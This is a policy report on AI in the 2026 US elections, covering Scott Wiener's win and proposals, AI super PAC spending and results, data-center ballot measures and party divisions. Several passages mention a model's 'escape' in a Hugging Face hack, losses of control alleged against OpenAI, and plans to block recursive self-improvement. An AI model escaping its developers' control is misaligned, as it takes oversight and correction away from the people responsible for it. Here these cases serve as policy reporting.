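Wiener's campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), which summarizes an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. The group, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, gets a substantial part of its money from Anthropic. It almost certainly spent the $3 million on Wiener's behalf rather than giving it to his campaign, because donors may give a House candidate only a few thousand dollars.

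Wiener's opponents objected that an AI company had indirectly helped elect one of the people who would regulate it. Wiener replied that the group backed him for his record, saying he was the first American legislator to write AI rules and get them passed.

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, two years before Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, so the donation cannot have prompted his interest in the subject. His claim to be first is true only of rules on frontier AI safety, since Colorado passed its law on AI discrimination in 2024.

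But the reply explains only why the group chose Wiener, and his critics also worried about what he might do for Anthropic in office. A company can gain influence without changing any politician's mind, by helping those who already agree with it to win. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53 while much of the industry opposed it. Wiener will also face reelection in 2028 and may want the same support again.

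So far, Wiener's positions do not look like favors to Anthropic. In October, the company showed members of Congress a draft bill that would have preempted state frontier AI laws, while Wiener opposes broad preemption. He also wants to stop recursive self-improvement, and he called METR's report on Anthropic's own models "very concerning." A vote on a bill that Anthropic supports and the main safety groups oppose would be a better test.

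Public First Action's $3 million probably didn't decide the election. If that money was part of the $18 million spent to back Wiener, his side would still have had about $15 million without it, three times as much as Chan's. The money could have mattered more early in the race, by making Wiener look like the favorite and attracting other donors.

### What Wiener wants from Congress

Before the election, Scott Wiener's campaign published a long program on AI, only part of which concerns catastrophic risk. Wiener also promised larger unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs to AI, and a tax on companies that make huge profits from it. The tax would apply to users of AI as well as developers, so a drug company that used AI to invent dozens of new medicines would pay it. Data centers would have to cover their own costs, so households would pay "not one dime more" for electricity or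 water because of them. These promises gave voters unfamiliar with frontier models a reason to care about AI policy.

On catastrophic risk, the program would restore much of what California had removed from Wiener's earlier bills. It would create a civilian federal regulator and require developers to meet minimum safety standards, with independent third parties checking compliance. Developers that broke the standards would pay steep fines. If a developer broke them repeatedly and willfully, a court could stop its work until it complied.

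Unlike SB 53, the program would let regulators read whatever a company had redacted from its published documents. Developers would also have to publish complete model specifications, which set out how a model is supposed to behave.

Wiener's demands grew after the election. In the MIT Technology Review interview, he added a kill switch requirement and said "We need to slow this down", according to Newsroom America. A month later, Lotz reported that he wanted Congress to block recursive self-improvement until strong safeguards exist, and perhaps permanently. This would halt one kind of research at every company, even those that had broken no rule, whereas his program would let a court halt development only at a company that kept breaking the rules.

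He also proposed capping the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, and directing computing toward consumer products and safety research. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips to develop new models and 40 percent to run existing ones for customers. If the cap were 30 percent, the company would have to move half of its development chips to other work. This would delay its next model but have little immediate effect on customers.

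Such a cap would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can do both kinds of work. A company can use the same AI agent to write code for customers, as part of a consumer product, or to write code for its next model, which is the automated research that Wiener most wants to slow. A regulator would need to know how the chips are used as well as how many there are, which would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centers.

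### What a first-term member can do

Wiener was one of 40 state senators, belonged to a large majority and could steer his own bills through the legislature. In the House he will be one of 435 members. On the early count, Democrats could lose 43 of their own votes and still pass a bill, so their leaders will rarely need his vote.

Wiener's committee seats will matter more than his vote. Most of the work on a bill happens in committee, where any committee member can question witnesses and propose amendments. The FRONTIER Act went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, which would probably also receive most of the bills that create an AI regulator. Party leaders seldom give freshmen a seat on this committee because so many members want one. Wiener's chances are somewhat better than usual, since Democrats will gain seats on every committee when they take the majority. If he doesn't get a seat,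 he can still propose amendments on the House floor, but for most major bills the House Rules Committee decides which amendments get a vote.

Wiener can introduce or co-sponsor bills from his first day. This will be more useful than usual in January 2027, because every unfinished AI bill will have expired and sponsors will be seeking co-sponsors for the new versions. He already has several bills to choose from. In the MIT Technology Review interview, he cited legislation from Ro Khanna as a model for a strong regulator. Khanna also planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, which limits the pace of development, contains much of what Wiener asked for in December.

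Testing and audits are the easiest of Wiener's aims to achieve. All three leading bills of December 2026 included some form of outside evaluation, and the White House was already telling developers to hire auditors. Wiener has spent three years negotiating the details with companies and knows which ones they try to weaken. He could, for example, propose an amendment that requires developers to report a model's escape even when nobody gets hurt, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed in his own law.

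Slowing development is much harder. A law to do it would probably need Trump's signature, and Trump has called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". Wiener is only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress can rein in AI, Newsroom America reported. He has asked for action within 100 days, or by mid-April 2027. A new agency would have to hire staff and write rules before it could limit anything, so even a law passed on his schedule might take effect too late for his purposes.

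Wiener also wants a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. A select committee is a temporary panel on a single subject, and in the House the Speaker chooses its members. The Center for American Progress supports the idea in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. A seat would suit a freshman with his expertise because seniority matters less for it than for seats on the most sought-after permanent committees. But select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor. Wiener could use one to question AI executives under oath and draw attention to a problem, but he would then have to persuade another committee to act on it.

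Wiener's most unusual asset is his public standing. Few new members can expect national reporters to ask for their opinion on a technical report within hours of their election. He will have competition from Ted Lieu, who already sat on the House Democrats' AI policy panel in June, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), and from Trahan, Beyer and Jacobs, who have their own bills. He may get further by helping one of them than by writing a rival bill. He told Mission Local that newer members in particular understand the need to regulate technology, so he may also find allies among the other freshmen, including Lasher.

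Wiener's opposition to broad preemption is more likely to succeed than his plans to slow AI, because it only requires Congress not to act. California elected 48 Democrats to the House in November. If at least 44 of them voted no, they could defeat any bill that had no Republican support. But a bill overriding state AI laws would probably attract many Republican votes, so the Californians would do better to persuade Democratic leaders not to schedule a vote on it. Pelosi was Speaker when she objected to the 2022 federal privacy bill, but Wiener will have to convince whoever holds that office.

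## Campaign money, voters and ballot measures in the 2026 elections

AI-focused super PACs spent more than $70 million on the 2026 congressional elections. Groups that want stricter AI rules outspent the industry's groups and did better in November, but much of their success came from backing Democrats, or attacking Republicans, in a Democratic landslide. Voters took their clearest stand on data centers, siding against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

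### How outside money influences policy

A super PAC can change policy by electing people who already agree with it, but this is expensive because Congress has 535 voting members and one close race can cost millions. It can spend less by visibly ending one politician's career, which gives hundreds of others a reason not to provoke it.

The cryptocurrency industry provided the model. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, built up a huge fund, punished candidates who favored regulation the industry opposed, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024 crypto groups spent about $40 million on the Ohio Senate race in which Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Fairshake took credit for his defeat almost immediately, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

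These groups also give money to candidates who would win anyway. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counted 171 contests in which crypto or AI groups spent money, and the outcome was never in doubt in 105 of them. This spending rewards loyalty and makes the groups look powerful. Fairshake advertised 86 wins in 93 races in 2026, but White found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

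Ads funded by AI super PACs often have nothing to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The same industry network backed both candidates. A vote won by either ad doesn't show what the voter thinks about AI, but the winning candidate knows who paid for the ad.

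Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the AI groups' work in both parties "will certainly have an effect" on votes in Congress. The crypto industry's record suggests a weaker effect. Congress passed one of the industry's priorities, the Genius Act, in 2025. But in September 2026 the Senate voted against advancing another, the Clarity Act, because of Democratic opposition (Lang and Price, 2026, *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*).

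### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the network that attacked Bores, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network works through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Alliance for a Better Future, a separate conservative group, is an ally.

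Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants binding rules for frontier developers and seeks support from both parties through Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the affiliated nonprofit.

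Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the company's money on elections, Sledge reported. That condition may have had little effect, because if Anthropic's money pays for lobbying, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in one reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Nonprofits of this kind generally don't have to name their donors, so outsiders cannot tell whose money it was.

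Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together concentrate on defeating candidates, and they want candidates to be afraid of taking the AI industry's money. Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, which gets its money from AI industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors. It supports AI safety rules and workers' rights, and says its goal is to "make AI money politically toxic". It had less than $400,000 in July. Tomorrow Together's leaders are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

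Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic's camp in their donations rather than with their own company's leaders.

### What the groups spent

By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6. The industry side spent $27.9 million, and groups favoring stricter rules spent $44.4 million. The count covers independent expenditures, which are payments made without a candidate's involvement for ads and other work supporting or opposing that candidate.

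White counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. That count is larger than Gage's even though it is three days older, so later spending cannot explain the difference. The two counts probably differ because they cover different committees. Gage used data from Transformer, which tracks a hand-picked set of political committees with known ties to the AI industry, according to its *About This Tracker*. Committees do not register as "AI" committees, so someone has to decide which ones to include.

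The final reports on the election came out on December 3. Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026) relays that MAGA Inc., the president's super PAC, spent $471 million and had almost nothing left. As of December 4, no revised total for the AI groups was known. The total will probably not change much, because super PACs must report large independent expenditures within a day or two in the last weeks of a campaign. The December reports are more useful for showing who gave late and how much money is left.

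The AI groups were fairly small spenders. Their $72.3 million was about 15 percent of what MAGA Inc. spent and less than half of crypto's $170.5 million.

The AI groups spent most of their money early. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, and that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and finished at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

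Sledge's sources thought the industry had realized how unpopular it was. This fits Sam Altman's statement in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a single-issue group also gets more influence for its money in primaries, because fewer people vote in them and voters cannot simply choose by party.

These totals leave out a lot. Leading the Future and its affiliates said by April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But the whole industry side spent only $27.9 million on candidates, and Leading the Future had just over $20 million left in November. Announced sums can include pledges, and independent expenditures exclude salaries and general advertising about AI policy. The federal figures also exclude state elections, although states have written most AI law. The Texas Tribune reported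 that a Meta-backed group spent over $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas.

It is also hard to tell which companies make the super PACs' ads. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The group argues that this arrangement illegally hides who makes the ads. No ruling on the complaint is known.

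### Results race by race

The table lists the main general election results involving AI groups. Most of the results come from Gage, and many of the dollar amounts come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Contest | Candidate | AI groups for or against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future for, $3.2 million to $4.8 million | Lost |
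| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future for, $590,000; Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future for, $509,000 in the primary; Guardrails Alliance against, $612,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future for | Won |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First for | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future for, $810,000 | Lost |
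| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future for, about $1 million | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future for, $171,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First against the opponent, $600,000 | Won |
| Ohio 7th | Brian Poindexter (D) | Public First for | Won |
| Pennsylvania 7th | Bob Brooks (D) | Public First for | Won |
| California 11th | Scott Wiener (D) | Public First for, over $3 million | Won |
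| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First for, $960,000 in the primary | Lost |
| Texas 9th | Alex Mealer (R) | Public First for | Lost |
| Texas 35th | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First for | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First for, $263,000 in the primary | Won |
| Ohio Senate | Jon Husted (R) | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together against | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall (R) | Tomorrow Together against; Alliance for a Better Future for | Lost |
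| Four House seats | Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan (all R) | Tomorrow Together against | All lost |
| Arizona 1st | Jay Feely (R) | Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
| California 34th | Jimmy Gomez (D) | Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |

Sources disagree on how much Leading the Future spent on Graham. Gage reports $3.2 million based on federal records, White reports nearly $4.1 million including the primary runoff, and Stan reports $4.8 million from two super PACs. By any of these figures, it was the most the network spent on a competitive general election race.

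They also disagree on how many competitive races the network entered. Hashim, writing the morning after the election, called South Carolina the only one. Gage counts three, adding Montana and North Carolina, and says the network lost all of them. Part of the disagreement is about timing. The network's reported money for Buckhout went into the March primary, which she won by about five points, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*, so her loss in November is weak evidence about what that money could do. Montana was still too close to call on November 4, so Hashim's count looks one race too low.

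Gage's claim that the network lost every competitive general election race also needs a qualification. She lists Moskowitz's win separately from the network's safe seats, which suggests his race was not entirely safe. White uses a clearer test, counting a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rates it as a toss-up or as only leaning toward one party.

### Whether money won the safety groups' races

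Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which want stricter AI rules, opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost. Guardrails Alliance had five targets and Tomorrow Together had six, with Husted on both lists.

Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from their party. If each of the ten had a 90 percent chance of losing without any AI money, and the races were independent, the chance that all ten would lose is about 35 percent. With an 80 percent chance each, it falls to about 11 percent, so a perfect record would take some luck but would not be very surprising.

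The races were not independent, because the same national swing hurt Republicans everywhere, so the chance that all ten candidates would lose was higher than calculated. In the extreme case, if all ten won or lost together and each had an 80 percent chance of losing, all ten would lose 80 percent of the time.

These percentages are only illustrations, and several targets may have had much better chances of winning. Marshall, for example, was running in Kansas, which Republicans normally win easily. But the Democrats' other gains support the same conclusion. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together intervened in at most six of the more than 40 House seats that changed hands, so Republicans lost many seats where neither group intervened.

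Gomez's defeat is the exception, since a swing toward Democrats does not explain why a sitting Democrat lost. It is the best evidence that one of these groups may have changed a result, but it is only one race, and incumbents lose for many local reasons.

Public First's results are a better test because it backed candidates of both parties. The four Democrats that Gage names all won, while four of the five Republicans lost. Wiener beat another Democrat, so party cannot explain that win, but party alone correctly predicts seven of the other eight results. If Public First's money had been decisive, its Republicans should have done better. The test is imperfect because the money for Marques and Ricketts went into their primaries, and Marques won the nomination.

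The November record also leaves out the safety side's most expensive race, which Bores lost in June. Public First spent about $15 million on Bores, roughly a third of everything the safety side spent on candidates.

The same caution applies to the industry's losses. Leading the Future's defeated candidates were all Republicans, and they might have lost even if no AI money had been spent. Other big spenders did badly too. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, and he won. *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent $446 million and that his candidates won one of 21 races.

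In South Carolina, however, the industry's support may have done some harm. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads against "Data Center Darline", and AI money made that attack more believable. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) called Andrews's win one of the most shocking results of the night. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, so she might have won even without the slogan.

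Politicians may still react to which groups' candidates won and lost, even if money decided few races. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less, which seems likely because the groups' threats work only if members believe them. But the industry's money could still hurt members in later elections. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left, says it is committed for several elections, and will not face a Democratic landslide in every one.

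### What voters said about AI

Gage reports that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll rated AI and data centers as crucial to their vote or a major influence on it. This is compatible with Hashim's judgment that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures.

Gage paraphrases the poll result without giving the exact wording. As she describes it, the question asked about AI and data centers together, so a voter worried only about electricity bills would count among the 56 percent. The figure also combines voters who called the issue a "crucial" factor with those who called it a "major" one. Voters can have several major factors, and someone who names AI may have preferred the same party for years.

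Suppose 560 of a district's 1,000 voters call AI a major factor in their vote, but 540 of them would have voted the same way regardless. If the other 20 switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, only 2 percent of the district's votes changed, but the margin moved by 40 votes, or four percentage points. That could have been enough to decide a close seat.

Some journalists attributed more of the election results to AI than Hashim did. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers contributed to Democratic victories. Newsweek supported a similar conclusion using scores it had given members of Congress on AI policy, which ranged from skeptic to booster. Of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated by the day after the election, 13 had booster scores.

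That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who survived were boosters. If 85 percent of all House Republicans in close races had booster scores, chance alone would produce about 13 out of 15. Newsweek also found that the parties' average scores were close in every category except data centers, where Republicans were much more favorable, so a booster score may partly reflect being a Republican.

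Ad spending shows more clearly what campaigns thought would work. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, nearly twice AI super PACs' total spending. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", with builders getting tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity and had trouble getting water.

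Campaigning on data centers did not always win elections. In a Utah primary in June, Karianne Lisonbee challenged Representative Blake Moore and made his position on a huge proposed data center a central issue. Moore had not opposed the project directly and still won, Axios reported.

### Data centers on the ballot

In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry in 40 of them, almost 20 of which were in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Hashim's early count was lower, at more than 30 restrictions passed. The difference may come from late results, or from places where voters rejected a measure that would have allowed construction.

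Opponents usually have to organize before a question reaches the ballot, so votes tend to happen where opposition is already strong, and the measures were not a representative sample of the country. But in a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek.

Local measures work through a community's control over land. Depending on state law and its own wording, a measure can ban or pause construction, tighten zoning rules or reverse approval of a particular project. Some measures are only advisory. They have little effect outside the community that votes on them. If one Ohio township bans data centers, a company can try to build in the next township, and the state legislature can often overrule both.

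Many local bans together could still slow the industry, especially if states join in. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data center capacity. Gina Hinojosa, the newly elected governor of Texas, planned a moratorium, according to Steinhorn.

The campaign around data centers was mostly about power, water, land and taxes. Brown attacked Husted for giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, citing a giant data center in northwest Ohio. Congressional Republicans responded with a bill, sponsored by Husted in the Senate, to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill did not pass. Neither party's argument concerned biological weapons or models escaping their developers' control.

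Some opponents connect data centers to the risks of AI itself. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies underestimated how much people hate both the data centers and AI systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". But voters who oppose a data center because of their electricity bills might accept it if the company built its own power plant, and the company could then use the data center to train a model with no safety rules.

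## What a party can do about AI without the presidency

Democrats did not control the White House or either house of Congress in 2025 and 2026. They could still state positions on AI, write bills, help block Republican ones and govern the states they held. In January 2027 they take over the congressional committees and gain much more say over federal spending and Trump's nominees. But they will still need either Trump's signature or a lot of Republican votes to pass a law.

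### Public positions

Stating a position is the weakest of these tools because it binds nobody. It mainly lets voters and companies know what to expect if the party wins.

Democrats talked about AI much more as 2026 went on. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes a study of 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates, carried out for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for tech regulation. Between January and mid-October, the candidates' mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. Data centers and phone bans in schools came up most, so a candidate could contribute to the increase without mentioning dangerous AI models.

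This talk did not produce a common program. In September, Winsor (2026) wrote in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that Democrats had done little to turn public anger at the industry into a platform, except partly on data centers, and that their leaders seemed reluctant to try. An early attempt at a program, a new Democratic commission on AI, drew complaints in January 2026. According to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), 11 advocacy groups told House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries that the commission's heads had deep ties to big tech companies. One of the heads, Ted Lieu, said the commission's aim was a federal standard.

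Vague positions will be harder to keep once Democratic leaders can schedule votes. In Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society expected progressives, centrists and conservatives to offer very different policies while all claiming to stand up to big tech.

### Bills and blocking

A minority party's bill rarely becomes law, but it can set the terms for a later negotiation. Companies and advocates find its faults early, and the sponsors have a draft ready when their party wins. The summer version of the FRONTIER Act had seemed the best that Democrats could get from a Republican Congress, but by December Trahan (2026) was calling its requirements "table stakes" in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. The updated bill would make developers report near misses, which would presumably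 include an escape like July's hack of Hugging Face.

Other Democratic proposals had little to do with catastrophic risk. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had a bill against algorithmic pricing, and House Democrats drafted a resolution opposing government bailouts of AI companies.

Democrats have achieved more by blocking AI legislation than by proposing it. Trahan recalls that after the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, the White House tried and failed to put the same ban into the annual defense bill. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a poll in which most Democrats and independents wanted congressional Democrats to resist Republican efforts to block state AI laws. Many Republicans also disliked the ban, so Democrats can't take all the credit for stopping it.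 From January, Democrats will need less Republican help, because their own leaders can keep such a ban out of any bill that reaches the floor.

### Governors and attorneys general

Democrats could make and enforce law only in the states, and Democratic governors signed all three frontier safety laws. Lieu used this as leverage in Washington, telling Axios he was asking the White House and the industry whether they wanted regulation from 17 states or from Congress. The threat works only if states keep legislating, so Democrats in Congress benefit when governors go further. Trahan writes that Governor Hochul wants to build on the RAISE Act.

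Attorneys general have coordinated more directly. Eight of them, for example, filed lawsuits against OpenAI together in October 2026. Working together lets states share documents and the cost of experts, and it prevents a company from ending the matter by settling with one state. But Republican attorneys general in Alabama and Florida have also taken action against OpenAI, so this is only partly a partisan tool. That may be an advantage, because judges and voters are less likely to dismiss the cases as a Democratic campaign.

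No party leader can give a governor orders. By the end of October, New York was the only state that had passed a moratorium on data centers, according to Mills and Curi. PoliticsHome reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, has attacked California Governor Gavin Newsom for opposing new taxes and regulations on big tech. Unlike Sanders, Newsom governs the state where many of these companies pay taxes and employ people.

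The new Congress doesn't change the states' legal powers, but it can use their findings too. A House committee could, for example, ask OpenAI to explain under oath each loss of control alleged in Bonta's lawsuit.

### What a majority adds

| Power | Votes needed | What Trump can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings and subpoenas | A committee majority, or only its chair under some committees' rules | Refuse to send officials or documents |
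| Spending bills | A House majority and usually 60 senators | Veto the bill and risk a government shutdown |
| Confirmation of nominees | A Senate majority | Choose someone else, or use temporary officials |

**Hearings and subpoenas.** In 2025 and 2026 Democrats could question the witnesses Republicans called. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, appeared before a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, after reports that Nvidia chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed him on an earlier claim to have counted every chip shipped to Megaspeed, and afterwards accused him of lying to Congress. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Republicans were just as harsh, but they also decided what would happen next. Hashim and colleagues expected many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take over.

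California's SB 53 gives no official the right to demand a company's internal records, but a congressional committee can subpoena them. If the company refuses, the committee has to go to court or ask Trump's Justice Department to prosecute. Hearings also tend to embarrass people more reliably than they produce information.

**Spending bills.** Congress has to fund the government every year, and a president who wants the money may accept conditions he would veto in a separate bill. Democrats could raise CAISI's budget, or forbid the Justice Department to spend anything on lawsuits against state AI laws, which would idle its AI Litigation Task Force for a year. As a minority, they could ask for this ban only in return for their votes in the Senate. From January they can put it in the House bill themselves. But they will also want concessions on health care, immigration and much else, and they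 seem unlikely to shut down the government over a task force that has barely changed any state law.

**Confirmations.** Democrats could delay Trump's nominees in 2025 and 2026 but could not defeat one without Republican votes. With a Senate majority, they can reject a nominee for attorney general or secretary of commerce, or delay the vote until the nominee makes a promise, such as to leave state AI laws alone. This works only when a post is vacant, and Trump can fill many posts with acting officials for months.

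### Khanna's regulator and a select committee

Ro Khanna wants Congress to create a strong federal AI regulator. The drawback for Democrats of doing so in 2027 is that Trump would choose its first head. The agency would have the power to stop dangerous models, but his appointee could decide that no model is dangerous. Congress could limit the problem by writing the safety standards into the law itself, but they might be out of date within a year.

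Khanna may get more practical power from another job, as the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, a post Jeffries gave him in January 2026. An unnamed advocate told Axios that the choice could be "a big win for Nvidia", while Khanna's spokesperson pointed out that tech leaders in his district have criticized him. If Democrats keep the committee, he would be the natural chair and could use it to investigate how American chips reach China.

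The plan for a select committee on AI itself is less definite. The Center for American Progress wants a joint committee with members from both houses, but as of early December the incoming leaders had made no known decision. The House can set up its own select committee by majority vote. A joint committee would also need the Senate's agreement, but not the president's.

The House select committee on global warming is a close precedent for a committee on AI. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, created it after Democrats took Congress in 2007 under a Republican president. It held hearings for four years but could not send bills to the floor, and Republicans abolished it when they won the House back. A committee on AI could similarly keep the subject in the news and train members who know little about it. Leaders could also use it to appear active while the committees that write laws do nothing.

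### What Democrats disagree about

Some Democrats put catastrophic risk first. Wiener and Bores built their careers on it, and Trahan, who has a broader agenda, still wants Congress to start there. They reason that a country can repair a bad labor market later but may not be able to recover from a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off. They also see an unusual chance of agreement with Republicans. But catastrophic risk is remote from most people's lives, and Trahan concedes that Americans "expect us to do more than merely prevent an AI-induced disaster".

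A second group starts with jobs, household bills and corporate power. Sanders wants a moratorium on AI data centers. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told The Bulwark's *Dems to America* that AI's cultural and economic impact would be the biggest issue in politics over the next decade, and warned that it "poisons our kids and destroys all of our jobs". Gage calls a similar camp of organizers and donors the AI populists, and says they believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself.

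These Democrats have the better evidence about voters. The New Republic reports that 73 percent of respondents in a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters, with extra respondents in swing districts, were concerned that AI would eliminate jobs. The progressive group Working Families Power helped run the poll, and people can be concerned without feeling strongly, but the result fits what happened to data centers in November. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, told Axios that "voters don't like subsidizing rich people".

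The two programs overlap less than their supporters sometimes suggest. A tax on AI profits does not keep a model from escaping, and a law that makes models safe could speed up job losses, because companies would trust the models with more work. Still, a politician can support both programs, as Wiener does, and a company that loses money because of one kind of law has less to spend on fighting the other.

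Other Democrats worry that the party is becoming hostile to technology in general. The centrist group Third Way complained in *Ctrl-Alt-Delete* (Horwitz and Freed, 2025) that the party's earlier embrace of innovation had turned into skepticism or "downright hostility". Dave Vorland, a former official in the Obama and Biden administrations, calls this the "techlash trap" in *Democrats have lost Silicon Valley* (CalMatters, 2026). He argues that after 2016 Democrats blamed tech companies for the party's own political failures and drove away founders, engineers and many younger voters who like the products. He wants a "pro-innovation progressivism" that still accepts guardrails where necessary, and points to the CHIPS Act, which subsidized semiconductor factories in partnership with industry.

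Vorland runs a project at Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders include Apple, Google and other tech companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025). The funding doesn't make him wrong, but his commentary cites no polling, and two months later Democrats won Congress after campaigning heavily against data centers. The claim that hostility to the industry loses elections looks weak after 2026, but it is more plausible that hostility drives away donors and technical advisers, some of whom a party will need if it wants to write competent AI rules. One House Democratic staffer made a more modest case, warning Axios that Democrats who simply condemn data centers could look as one-sided as Republicans.

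Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona tries to combine the economic complaint with optimism. In *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, Kelly (2026) writes that if there is a race, its finish line must be economic opportunity for all Americans. Almost any Democrat could agree with this, which is useful in a campaign, but it doesn't settle whether the government should be able to stop a model.

### Republicans outside the White House line

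Republicans disagree about AI at least as much. Brian Babin, a Texas congressman, takes a position close to the White House's in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026). He argues that the United States is in a race with China and needs smart policy instead of government control.

Nathaniel Moran, another Texas Republican, accepts the race but reaches a different conclusion. Hashim and colleagues summarize his essay for Transformer's December 2026 series *2028: The AI Election* as arguing that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Moran had already co-sponsored one such safeguard, the AI Kill Switch Act, with Lieu. A shutdown requirement fits his argument because it puts little burden on a company until something goes wrong. Limits on the pace of development, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, are much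 harder to reconcile with moving fast.

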